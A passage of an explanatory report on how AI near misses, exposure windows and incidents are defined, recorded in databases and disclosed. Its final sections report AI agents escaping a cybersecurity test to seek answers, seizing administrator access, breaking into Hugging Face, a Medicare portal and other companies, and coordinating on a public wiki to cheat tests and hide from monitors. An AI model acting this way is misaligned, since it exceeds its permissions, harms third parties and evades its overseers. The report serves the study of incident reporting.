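Microsoft said that the link had exposed no customer data, which describes what the files contained but not whether strangers had copied them. Wiz warned that the use of such links is hard to monitor, so a company may be unable to find out who used one.

An exposure at xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, was shorter but continued for almost two months after a warning. The security journalist Brian Krebs reported in May 2025 that an xAI employee had left an API key in public code on GitHub. The key gave access to at least 60 private models, some apparently adapted for SpaceX and Tesla. GitGuardian, a company that scans GitHub for leaked credentials, had alerted the employee on 2 March. The key still worked on 30 April, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team, and the code disappeared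 within hours. xAI did not answer Krebs's questions, so outsiders do not know whether anyone else had used the key.

xAI's window therefore stayed open for at least 59 days after somebody had noticed it. Better scanning would not have helped, because the warning went to one employee and apparently no further. As with Anthropic's ninety-minute response to its contractors' misuse, xAI's response within hours covers only the end of the window, so a record also needs the date of the first warning.

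Both windows have unusually precise dates because GitHub keeps a public history of code changes. The people who found the link and the key wanted to help, but a criminal running the same scans could have found either one and told nobody. An outsider's report is therefore some evidence that others could have got in. Most gaps in AI safeguards are harder to see from outside. An internet scan can find an open database, but it could not have revealed that Anthropic's classifiers were off on platforms reserved for contractors.

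### Near misses in European law

NIS2, a 2022 EU directive on cybersecurity in sectors such as energy, transport and health, legally defines near misses. *Article 6 Definitions* describes a near miss as an event that could have compromised data or services but that was "successfully prevented from materialising or that did not materialise", which includes events avoided by luck as well as those that were stopped.

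Read literally, this definition covers an enormous number of events. People in Belgium forwarded nearly 10 million suspicious emails to a government service in 2025, many of which could have compromised somebody's data. Knake and colleagues use a narrower definition that requires at least one control to have failed before the bad outcome was avoided. An email that a spam filter deletes would not qualify. If an employee clicked on a link in a fraudulent email but the fake website was already gone, that would be a near miss, because the employee's caution had failed.

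van Steen and colleagues sort near misses by whether a person or a system prevented the harm, and whether they did so by acting or by failing to act. An example in which a person acted is the 2016 theft from Bangladesh's central bank. Attackers sent false payment instructions for nearly a billion dollars, and a Deutsche Bank employee queried one in which "foundation" was spelt "fandation". The query saved about $850 million to $870 million. But the attackers had already got away with about $81 million, so the event was an incident for that money and a near miss only for the rest.

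Sorting near misses by what stopped them helps an organisation decide what to do next. It can train others to spot what an alert employee spotted, but it gains no defence it can reuse from an attack that failed because the criminal's website happened to be offline.

EU countries must require organisations covered by NIS2 to report significant incidents, but legislators disagreed about near misses and left reporting those voluntary. The European Union's *Article 30 Voluntary notification of relevant information* (2022) lets organisations notify national response teams or authorities of near misses, whether or not the directive covers them. A voluntary report brings no additional obligations, but Article 30 doesn't offer a waiver of penalties like the one American pilots get for reporting to NASA.

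It is hard to say how many near-miss reports this route has produced. Belgium received 635 notifications in 2025, almost half of them from organisations not formally subject to NIS2, according to the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's *Quarterly Cyber Threat Report (QCTR) Event*. Some organisations do report voluntarily, but the centre classes these notifications as incidents and does not count near misses separately.

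EU-wide totals would not help much either. *Incident Reporting* (2026), by a member of Austria's national response team, CERT.at, argues that countries may apply such different thresholds that adding up their reports is pointless. In the Austrian data, voluntary reports involve malicious activity much more often than compulsory ones. If voluntary reporting increased, attacks would therefore appear to make up a growing share of incidents, even if the incidents themselves had not changed.

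### Why companies rarely report near misses

The best-known proposal to change this is a Cyber Safety Reporting System modelled on NASA's, which Bair, Bellovin and colleagues (2018) set out in *That Was Close! Reward Reporting of Cybersecurity "Near Misses"*. Companies would voluntarily report near misses to a neutral party, possibly in return for a reward such as protection from liability, and researchers could study the reports for common mistakes and effective defences. In the draft first circulated in December 2017, Bair and colleagues accept that compulsory reporting would produce better data and make companies bear more of the costs of poor security, but warn that it would be difficult to introduce and might cost more than it was worth.

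*Voluntary Reporting of Cybersecurity Incidents* (Bellovin 2017) identifies legal risk as the main obstacle to reporting. It says company lawyers need assurance that a report will not expose the company to more liability, which they can have only if regulators agree. Near misses should be easier to start with, because a company that says it caught an intruder trying a known flaw reveals much less than one that admits losing the data of 145 million people, and it has fewer potential claimants.

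The advantage is only partial, because a company may not know at first which kind of event it has had. Knake and colleagues point out that some apparent near misses turn out on investigation to be incidents, so a company that promptly reports a blocked attack may discover a month later that the attack succeeded. They suggest a single desk that would pass each report to all the relevant regulators, with the report counting as evidence of a good-faith effort to comply.

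Companies also have little to gain. A company that reports pays for the investigation, while most of the benefit goes to others who face the same attackers. In the 2020 SolarWinds campaign, for example, attackers hid malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' network-management software, and thousands of organisations installed them. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, blocked an intrusion and traced it to its own SolarWinds server, but did not investigate in depth how the attackers had got there. Knake and colleagues think that a deeper investigation, or wider sharing, might have exposed the campaign sooner.

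That judgement is made with hindsight. Security companies block intrusions every day, and most do not lead to an international spying campaign. A shared record might still have helped, even without a deeper investigation. One blocked intrusion through a SolarWinds server looks like a local problem, but three reports from different companies would have pointed to the software they shared.

Another difficulty is defining a near miss. Bellovin and Shostack asked the US government to supply a definition and to clarify how regulators would treat near-miss reports. The EU has since supplied a definition, but van Steen and colleagues found in 2026 that organisations still concentrate on reacting to incidents. They also cite a recent review which concluded that the field mostly has examples of near misses rather than clear definitions. According to Dixon and Frase's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident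 Reporting* (2024), the US government has been moving from voluntary standards towards compulsory reporting of security incidents. Companies that must report incidents by a deadline will probably put those reports ahead of optional ones about events that did no damage.

Anonymity is also harder to provide in computer security than in aviation. Bellovin observes that many planes land at Chicago's O'Hare airport each day, so a report about a landing there need not identify the crew. Large companies' computer systems are more distinctive, and attackers may read published reports to learn which defences caught them. Leading AI developers would be even easier to identify because there are only a handful of them. Even with every name and date removed, a report that a developer had run its models without biological classifiers for eleven months would leave very few candidates.

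## How AI incident databases treat events without harm

Public AI incident databases mostly avoid the problem of anonymity because their editors work from already published material. But they miss unpublished events, and events that hurt no one rarely make the news. Those that do may get a full record, a lesser kind of entry or no entry, depending on the database.

### How an event becomes a record

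Anyone can submit an article, court filing or social media post to the AI Incident Database. A human editor checks that it describes a specific event, that AI played a real part in it, and that there was harm or "near harm". The editor adds articles about a known event to its record and opens a new record for a new event. The editors use the word "incident" for both near misses and events that caused harm.

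The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) limits near harm to cases where the system helped create a chain of events that could readily have caused harm and something independent of the system stopped it. An example is a robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power. If the robot instead detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, the event usually doesn't qualify, because a built-in safeguard worked as designed.

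Without this rule, every reply that a chatbot's filter blocked could become a record. But the rule also excludes some useful cases. Suppose the medicine chatbot's dose filter fails and a second automatic check catches the overdose. This is a near miss under the definition Knake and colleagues use in computer security, because one control failed. The AI Incident Database would probably leave it out, because both checks are part of the system.

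Reports that fall short of near harm can enter the database as "issues". By late 2022 the editors had a backlog of reports about risks that had not yet led to a specific event, such as research showing that slight changes to street signs could fool image-recognition software. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) created the issue category for these reports in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*. To let editors group repeated failures, they also introduced the "variant", a new event that involves the same system as a known incident and has similar causes and harms.

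Some exposures do not even qualify as issues. If a company's AI programme exposes staff data through ordinary access controls, Atherton and McGregor consider the case outside the database's scope because no AI component caused the leak. Microsoft's storage link, which exposed 38 terabytes of data, would probably be out of scope for the same reason.

Language models do most of the sorting for the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event into clusters. The models use a summary of each AI-related cluster to label it an incident, a hazard or unrelated. They then label the individual articles, and the cluster takes the most common label. For example, a cluster first labelled an incident becomes a hazard if two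 of its three articles are labelled hazards.

The label therefore depends partly on how journalists wrote the story. If two reporters stress what might have happened and one reports a victim, the monitor can still label the event a hazard. The OECD's definition of a hazard suits exposures well because it covers circumstances as well as events. But the monitor draws only on news outlets, so it leaves out a gap that a company describes in its own risk report until a journalist writes about it.

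AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is a third catalogue, curated by hand. The definition quoted by Sidhu and colleagues describes an incident as a sudden, publicly known event that amounts to some kind of crisis, loss or disruption and "causes or potentially causes harm". The word "potentially" allows near misses to be included. An exposure window fits the definition poorly because it is seldom sudden and may disrupt nothing, although it might be included as a controversy.

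*The Agent Incident Registry* (September 2026) covers AI agents, meaning systems that act through tools such as web browsers. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) gathered 602 candidate cases and merged the duplicates, which left 487 records. Each record needs a source and a supporting verbatim quotation. Curators must also code how the agent failed, including what triggered the failure, how independently the agent was acting and what guardrails were in place.

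The registry has a separate field for whether a real party suffered a consequence. In July 2025 a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions not to change anything. The registry codes this as realised harm. In June 2025 researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data. Nobody documented harm to a customer, so the registry codes that case as demonstrated rather than realised.

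The registry holds few near misses, although 303 of its 487 records involve no realised harm. Of those 303, 280 are flaws that researchers disclosed responsibly or attacks that they staged as demonstrations. The other 23 came from attacks in the wild or from agents going wrong without an attacker. Kumar and colleagues disclose a conflict of interest, because their employer sells security products for agents.

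Applying each database's definitions to two earlier cases gives roughly the following results, though an editor could reasonably disagree with some of them.

| Database | Visa forms filed on a live government site | Biological classifiers off for eleven months |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | incident (near harm) | issue |
| OECD monitor | hazard, if news outlets cover it | hazard, if news outlets cover it |
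| AIAAIC | incident, if the filings count as a disruption | perhaps a controversy |
| Agent Incident Registry | record without realised harm | probably no record, because no agent was involved |

### Why nobody should compare the totals

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) gives totals of 1,460 incidents for the AI Incident Database, and 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards for the OECD's monitor. The difference in incident totals does not mean that the OECD has found six times as much harm.

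The 1,460 records include near misses. Each record has a single field for parties "harmed or nearly harmed", so a researcher would have to read the entries to remove the near misses. The OECD includes near misses in its 5,312 hazards, along with warnings about vulnerabilities and other potential dangers. Neither database therefore gives a usable count of near misses.

The OECD's total also contains many duplicates. Its software adds articles to an event for only four days, so later articles about the same event are likely to appear as separate events. Mengesha and colleagues searched both databases for cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, among US users. For 2025 they found 77 matches in the OECD's monitor, but removing duplicates and general stories about the problem left only three individual cases.

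The AI Incident Database had 12 matches for the same year: six individual cases, three safety tests and three broader accounts. One record can cover a single death or tens of thousands of conversations. Two of the broader accounts raised the estimated number of harmful conversations in the 12 records to between 10,014 and 110,025.

Repeated events make the totals even harder to interpret. The twenty visa applications could be one incident in the AI Incident Database, since its editors may treat a bounded series as a single event. They may also open separate records for parts of a series that are useful on their own, so the May and August filings could each get one. The Agent Incident Registry gives a whole campaign one record, however many victims or files it involves. In the OECD's monitor, the number of entries could depend on whether newspapers covered the story again after four days.

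Some events have no clear beginning or end. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm entered the process, and the harm continued long after the accusations, as some children went into foster care. The AI Incident Database assigns each incident one main date. A single date is good enough for a car crash, but it omits how long an exposure window lasted, which is the most important fact about such a window.

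### What the news leaves out

Events that caused no harm make up a larger share of hospital staff's reports than of journalists'. In the hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported incidents had caused no harm. Hazards make up only 37% of the OECD's entries, even though the category is much wider than near misses. The most likely explanation is that nurses report what they see at work, whereas journalists usually need a victim, a lawsuit or a striking demonstration to write a story.

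Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages that an event must pass before it appears in a public database. The harm must be detectable, someone must recognise that AI was involved, a record must survive, someone must disclose it, the database must pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition. Events are lost at each stage, and these losses compound.

Suppose, for illustration, that an event with a victim has a 70% chance of passing each of the six stages, so it reaches the database about 12% of the time. A near miss might have a 10% chance of detection and a 10% chance of disclosure, because nobody is hurt and nobody complains. If its chances at the other four stages are still 70%, it reaches the database about 0.24% of the time, or roughly one-fiftieth as often. The database could then contain fewer near misses than harms even if near misses were ten times as common.

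Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, writes that the AI Incident Database over-represents events that attract attention or bear on current public debates. The choice of sources can also change the share of records that involve harm, even when the behaviour of AI agents has not changed. Among the 336 registry records in which a generative AI agent acted, 24% involved realised harm. When Kumar and colleagues removed the ten websites that had supplied the most records, the share rose to 40%.

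None of these databases has a denominator, and Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to present incident counts as safety rates without one. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* avoids the problem by tracking each theme's share of media coverage, which measures attention rather than risk.

Mengesha and colleagues show how much a denominator can matter. They estimate that chatbots gave US users a harmful or inadequate reply in 2.4 million conversations about suicide or self-harm in 2024, and in 4 million in 2025. Over the same period, the total number of these conversations grew from about 4 million to 12 million. The number with a bad reply rose by two-thirds, but their share of the total fell from 60% to about 33%.

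The incident databases contributed very little to that result. It rests on estimates of user numbers and on figures OpenAI published about how its own models handled difficult test conversations. Mengesha and colleagues applied those figures to all the main chatbots, so if OpenAI's rivals improved less, the share of bad replies fell less than estimated. The researchers rate their confidence as medium and, using their model, estimate a 58.6% chance that use grew while harm per use fell.

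### Sorting events by harm or by cause

Researchers can label the events in a database to help others find similar cases. Some sets of labels, or taxonomies, describe the harm and others describe the cause. Only one of the four main taxonomies has a clear way to record harm that did not happen.

| Taxonomy | What it classifies | Place for unrealised harm |
|---|---|---|
| CSET AI Harm Taxonomy | harm, both tangible (such as injury or financial loss) and intangible | yes: separates harm events, near misses and issues |
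| MIT domain taxonomy | type of risk or harm, in seven domains and 24 subdomains | no separate category |
| Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) | cause: what the system was for, how it worked and what went wrong technically | none |
| MIT causal taxonomy | cause: who or what acted, whether intentionally, and at what stage | none |

*Adding structure to AI Harm*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, also grades harm by how imminent it was. GMF annotators mark each entry "known" or "potential" depending on whether they are sure of the failure's cause or only suspect it. Readers could easily mistake this label for a similar grade of harm, but the harm in an entry marked "potential" may have actually occurred.

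The two approaches differ on the visa applications. A CSET annotator would look for an observable loss. The State Department processed none of the forms, so the event would be a near miss at most. If officials had processed the forms and a real applicant had lost an appointment as a result, the same model behaviour would have been a harm event.

A GMF annotator would record the goal of filling in a form, the language model that attempted it, and the likely technical causes. The annotator might list the reason the model moved from the practice copy to the live site only as a "potential" cause. These labels would be the same whether the department had processed none of the applications or all twenty.

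Whether an event happened to cause harm therefore affects how it is classified under CSET but not under GMF. A search for harm events under CSET would leave out the visa case, while a search for its cause under GMF would return it alongside failures that did damage. This makes GMF more useful to an engineer who wants to prevent a repeat, and CSET to someone who wants to know who was hurt.

Exposures are harder to label than near misses. Hoffmann's analysis depends on a "chain of harm", a series of events leading from the use of an AI system to the damage. An annotator could say the missing biological classifiers made misuse easier, and misuse is one of the six mechanisms she identifies. But nobody found a case of misuse to complete the chain.

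Researchers have applied the CSET and GMF taxonomies to only some of the records in the AI Incident Database. In 2024, Paeth and colleagues counted 214 entries with CSET labels and 188 with GMF labels, out of more than 750. Hoffmann notes that CSET's original sample was not random, so the share of near misses in it is not a reliable estimate of the share in the whole database.

Public reports often leave the outcome unclear. Annotators using an earlier CSET taxonomy recorded whether each event had caused harm or nearly caused it. On its page about that taxonomy, the AI Incident Database lists 41 entries with harm, 15 near misses and 44 entries that were unclear or unknown. Because there are almost three times as many unclear entries as near misses, any estimate of how common near misses are would depend mostly on how a researcher treated the unclear ones.

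Language models could label far more records. MIT's *Incident view* shows the output of a model that classifies reports from the AI Incident Database and scores the severity of harm in ten categories. The AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI incident classification* acknowledges that the tool misclassifies some incidents, although the tool stores a short justification for each decision so that people can check it. Better software would not help where the original article did not establish what happened.

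### Whether the proposed repairs would capture an exposure window

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 propose better ways to record or analyse AI incidents. The eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers is a good test of these proposals because its cause is known, it covered a very large number of exchanges, and no harm from it has been confirmed.

Kumar and colleagues respond by requiring more detail about how the failure happened. For an exposure, the most important detail is which safeguard was missing, and the registry has a field for guardrails. But the public sources did not establish how the controls had performed in 390 of the 487 records (80%), and they did not establish the agent's level of access to tools in any record. A compulsory field makes these gaps visible, but it cannot fill them if nobody has published the facts.

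Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, go further and argue that developers should keep activity logs and make them available to investigators. Public databases usually lack sensitive material such as an agent's written reasoning, which can show why it made a mistake. The paper's method also works for hazards. It would help more with the visa case, where investigators could reconstruct a sequence of actions, than with the classifier gap, where the main failure was a wrong setting and the missing flags were part of the problem.

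Sidhu and colleagues offer a reporting template that comes closer. Reporters enter when an event started, when someone detected it and when the system returned to normal, and mark each date as known, estimated or unknown. For the classifier gap, the reporter could enter May 2025 as the start and April 2026 as the end, and mark the date of detection as estimated. Follow-up reports can correct earlier ones, so one could have updated the number of Anthropic's evaluation incidents from three to four.

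In describing an event's impact, reporters using the template must say who or what the event affected, how, and what type of harm it caused. The list of harms ranges from physical injury to damage to reputation, with "other" at the end but no option for "none found". Anthropic would have to write "none found" under "other" or choose a harm that it had no evidence of.

The template also has a field for the number of users affected, but none for the number who could have been. The 50,000 contractors and 133 million exchanges would have no obvious place in it, and neither would the search that found no clearly concerning misuse. The template would therefore record the length of the window well, but not the strength of the evidence that nothing had happened. Adding the fields for traffic, search method and findings from the record of the gap set out earlier would fix this.

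Mengesha and colleagues start with a question rather than a form. Their format, SORT, specifies the subject, the opportunity for harm, the risk event and the timeframe. For the classifier gap, the question might be how many of the contractors who held open-ended conversations with unfiltered models obtained harmful help with a biological weapon between May 2025 and April 2026. This is clearly better than asking whether there was an incident, because the analyst must name both the harm and the people who could have caused it.

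The calculation that follows does not suit a record of zero harms. The method treats each quantity as positive and sets its range by dividing and multiplying a central estimate by an uncertainty factor. If the central estimate is zero, the range is also zero, even if the search for harms was poor. The analyst would have to ask experts for a plausible figure instead and, under the method's rules, abstain if their range spanned more than a factor of 100. Anthropic's estimates of the danger from new biological weapons covered a 400-fold range, so a similar spread here would produce no classification.

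Abstaining would be honest, and Mengesha and colleagues regard it as a finding in itself. They also acknowledge that their method works poorly for deliberate attacks, because attackers do not declare themselves and failed attacks go unreported. The method also compares totals for two periods, so if a safeguard failed in March and an engineer restored it in June, comparing one year with the next could miss the change.

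The same format works better for counting exposure than for counting harm. The self-harm example is already close to this, since it counts bad replies, most of which presumably did not lead to self-harm. An analyst could also ask how many days each year a safeguard was missing, across all the platforms where a developer had promised it. A developer with good logs could answer this even if it had found no harm, but a database that relies on the news could not.

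## What voluntary, prompted and leaked disclosures reveal

In 2026 the public learned through voluntary disclosures, prompted disclosures and leaks that AI models had acted outside their instructions. A disclosure is voluntary if the developer publishes an account without being asked, and prompted if the developer confirms an event only after a journalist, a researcher or the affected organisation has raised it. In a leak, employees talk to reporters without permission. The incident databases can record only what becomes public in one of these ways.

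### Hugging Face and OpenAI

Hugging Face, the affected company, was the first to disclose the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the intrusion from start to finish. The company did not know which model had powered the agent and was still checking whether the intruder had reached any customers' data.

The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe, according to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems, which nobody at first connected with Hugging Face. On 20 July staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. OpenAI told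 Hugging Face that day that its models were probably responsible, and told the public on 21 July.

In that first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said that its models had broken out of a cybersecurity test to look for the answers, and that its own security team had discovered the activity. It did not mention that agents in separate runs had left each other messages, or that staff had seen earlier signs of trouble. A week later it added that the models had used four accounts on four other services. On 29 July, Fortune (2026) was still waiting for key dates, and credited Hugging Face with publishing the exact dates of the attack. At a Las Vegas conference in August, OpenAI executives described events from May for the first time, according to a later article in Fortune (2026).

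By the end of August, the public account of the incident began two months earlier than it had in July. In late May, an internal team had seen an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the same cybersecurity test, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. They closed the routes they knew about, and the tests resumed on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

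The earlier events were near misses for a break-in at another company, and OpenAI's staff had noticed several of them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or what communication between agents might mean. Like TWA's pilots in 1974, they lacked a warning that someone else had, but here everyone worked for the same company. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. This is unusually good evidence that acting on near misses might have prevented an AI incident, but it is only one case, and the important alerts are much easier to pick out now than they were in June.

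OpenAI also let outsiders examine the incident. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they learned in six days at the company. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. Their investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, so it left out the signs in May and the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. They state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. This assurance is useful, but it applies only to the period they studied. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that OpenAI set the terms of the review.

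### The German wiki

Nolan writes mainly about an event that OpenAI had not disclosed. The company's agents had been using DseWiki, a largely dormant German programming wiki that anyone can edit, to swap tips on cheating in tests and hiding from human monitors. The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, attributed more than 15,000 edits to AI agents. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI.

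The programmer Simon Willison dates the first posts to 24 May. A human moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and started deleting them. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June, stopped on 22 June, and returned for a last flurry on 1 and 2 July. Nolan says the episode lasted roughly two months, but these dates span less than six weeks.

OpenAI confirmed the episode in early September, after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees had told Reuters that they had known about it for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees, which does not answer the allegation about executives. It also did not say when it had learned of the wiki.

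The Nightingale researchers tried to work out for themselves when OpenAI learned of the agents. The agents' activity stopped abruptly after visits from people or organisations linked to known OpenAI addresses, and the researchers concluded that OpenAI staff had probably found the agents and shut them down. If so, somebody at OpenAI knew by about 22 June, eleven weeks before the company confirmed it and more than two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The inference is reasonable but not certain, because the visits do not show who was looking or whether they told anyone. The flurry of activity in July also suggests that any shutdown was incomplete.

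OpenAI had told at least one regulator about the wiki. On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from the company, but would not say when.

### The Australian Medicare portal

The best-documented delay concerns Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. In November the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from them, sometimes to the minute.

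Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a portal for Medicare statistics and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September the company emailed an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. The agency's staff read the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI's email.

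Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public at the United Nations on 23 September. According to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), he said nobody believed at that stage that the agent had accessed personal information. In its email, OpenAI had also reported no evidence that the model had reached patient records.

The breach took 96 days to become public. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find it and another 29 to tell Services Australia, and Albanese spoke 13 days later. OpenAI was not solely responsible for those last 13 days. In the released messages, government staff worried that the company would announce the breach before they were ready to.

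The extent of the problem was also unclear at first. Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (2026) reported that three other government systems might have been compromised. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, apologised for unauthorised access to Australian government "websites", in the plural. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reported that OpenAI attributed the breach to an internal model in training that lacked the safeguards on its public products. Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) adds that OpenAI admitted it should have shared preliminary findings sooner instead of finishing its internal investigation first.

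OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach two weeks before it published its technical report on Hugging Face. Most of the activity on the wiki was two months old by then. A company that publishes a long and candid report on one event may therefore still have others to report. In July OpenAI had said it had not identified any other activity as severe or as large in scale as the Hugging Face intrusion. That may still be true, but the statement did not rule out a breach of a government health portal.

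### One fault at Google and Anthropic

Google disclosed its case only when The Wall Street Journal, which had the story first, asked for comment, according to Fischer and Presta. In May, Google's model Gemini broke into the systems of three companies during a test run by Irregular, the firm that had also built Anthropic's exercises. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that Irregular notified the relevant developers in late July and that Google confirmed the break-ins on 18 September. Google had felt that the events did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). It had contacted the affected companies, but Sabin does not say when.

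The break-ins Anthropic found in its July look-back review had the same origin. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the firm had given a fictional company a name that matched a real web domain, and that the models had internet access. It dates the first public disclosure by a customer to 30 July and says later disclosures involved the same underlying issue.

The Anthropic and Google cases are the closest thing to a controlled comparison among the events of 2026. Both developers used the same tester, their models ran into the same fault, and each developer learned of the problem in late July and at first knew of three victims. Anthropic published about a week after it began searching, while Google took seven or eight weeks and spoke only when asked. The difference seems to reflect the companies' choices more than the severity of the events. Gemini and one of Anthropic's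 models both stopped once they had identified the victims as real companies. Google may have considered its case milder for that reason, but Anthropic still published.

Irregular's account names none of its customers, so someone who read only that account would have known that several developers had the problem, but not which ones.

### Visa applications and a false police tip

Anthropic disclosed the twenty visa applications in October, along with several other unintended actions by its models. The State Department said nobody had compromised its systems. It is unclear when Anthropic discovered the applications. The model filed them in two separate months, so either the company had not noticed the first ones by August or its response did not prevent more.

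Hoefer gives fuller dates for another of these episodes, in which a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay of roughly two months. Anthropic reported the tip fairly soon after detecting it, but a voluntary disclosure can still reach the affected party long after the event.

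### A breach known only from a leak

In July 2024 the New York Times, citing two people familiar with the breach, reported that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023. The hacker had copied details about the design of OpenAI's technology from employees' discussions, but had not reached the systems where the company builds and keeps its models. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023. They did not tell the public or the FBI, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners and they believed he was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

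No AI system misbehaved, so this was an ordinary security breach, not an AI incident. It is still relevant because everyone at the company could have known about it for more than a year before the public did, so hundreds of people can evidently keep quiet about an event for that long.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Happened | Developer noticed | Affected party told | Made public | First to speak publicly | What came out later |
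|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal messages | early 2023 | by April 2023 | staff and board, April 2023 | July 2024 | New York Times, from a leak | – |
| Hugging Face | 9–13 July 2026 | 19–20 July; warning signs from late May | 20 July, but it had already found the intrusion | 16 July | Hugging Face; OpenAI followed on 21 July | OpenAI's role; the earlier warning signs |
| German wiki | 24 May–2 July 2026 | unknown; perhaps by 22 June | unknown; a moderator noticed on 2 June | early September | outside researchers and Reuters | agents' activity on other websites |
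| Medicare portal | 19 June 2026 | by 12 August | 10 September | 23 September | Australia's prime minister | emails showing delays at OpenAI and in government |
| Gemini tests | May 2026 | late July, from Irregular | date unknown | 18 September | Wall Street Journal | – |
| Anthropic's tests | from January 2026 | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July | Anthropic | a fourth incident |
| Visa applications | May and August 2026 | date unknown | date unknown | October | Anthropic | – |
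| False police tip | July 2026 | late September | early October | October | Anthropic | – |

Detecting an event often took longer than disclosing it. If OpenAI had promised to notify victims within three days of discovery, Services Australia would have been told 26 days sooner, but the 54-day delay before that would have remained. For the police tip, a similar promise would have saved about a week at most. In both cases, better monitoring would have shortened the delay more than faster notification.

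The delay also depends on what counts as noticing. OpenAI published only one day after it had linked its models to Hugging Face, but about eight weeks after one of its teams first saw agents reaching the internet without permission. The first figure measures how quickly OpenAI admitted an incident, and the second measures how long someone at the company had known about an exposure that made the incident possible.

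OpenAI handled disclosure differently in its three cases in 2026. It published within a day when Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was looking for the culprit. It took 29 days to notify Services Australia, which had announced nothing, and it confirmed the wiki episode only after a news report. This suggests that a developer discloses faster once the affected party has announced the incident. However, the attack on Hugging Face was also the most serious of the three, which alone might explain the quick publication, and three cases are too few to tell which explanation is right.

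### What each route adds

Developers that choose to publish can give details that nobody outside the company has. OpenAI reported that its agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. It also examined which tasks had triggered this behavior. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700. This finding gives other developers a reason to watch most closely when a model is stuck, and no reporter could have obtained it without the company's records.

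Even voluntary reports give details of incidents much more often than the total number of runs. Irregular says incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, but it does not publish the counts behind that rate. The rate is consistent with Anthropic's July figures, which come to about 0.4 in 10,000. OpenAI searched billions of runs but did not give a total for the events it found, so readers cannot calculate a rate. Neither Sabin nor Fischer and Presta give the number of runs for Gemini.

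Irregular's rate also sounds smaller than it is, because the firm typically runs at least thousands of simulations before a model's release. If a developer needed 5,000 advanced simulations per release, a rate of 0.5 in 10,000 would mean about one break-in for every four releases while the fault lasted.

Leaks and compelled documents can reveal facts that companies seldom volunteer about themselves. OpenAI employees told Reuters that colleagues had known about the wiki for weeks, and the papers released in Canberra show when OpenAI wrote to the government and how long officials took to react. But neither source gives a denominator, and an employee who leaks may know only part of the story. The Hugging Face case is unusual in having a victim's account, the developer's report and an outside investigation. Readers can check each against the other two, which is more useful for verification than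 any further detail from OpenAI would be.

### How one disclosure led to others

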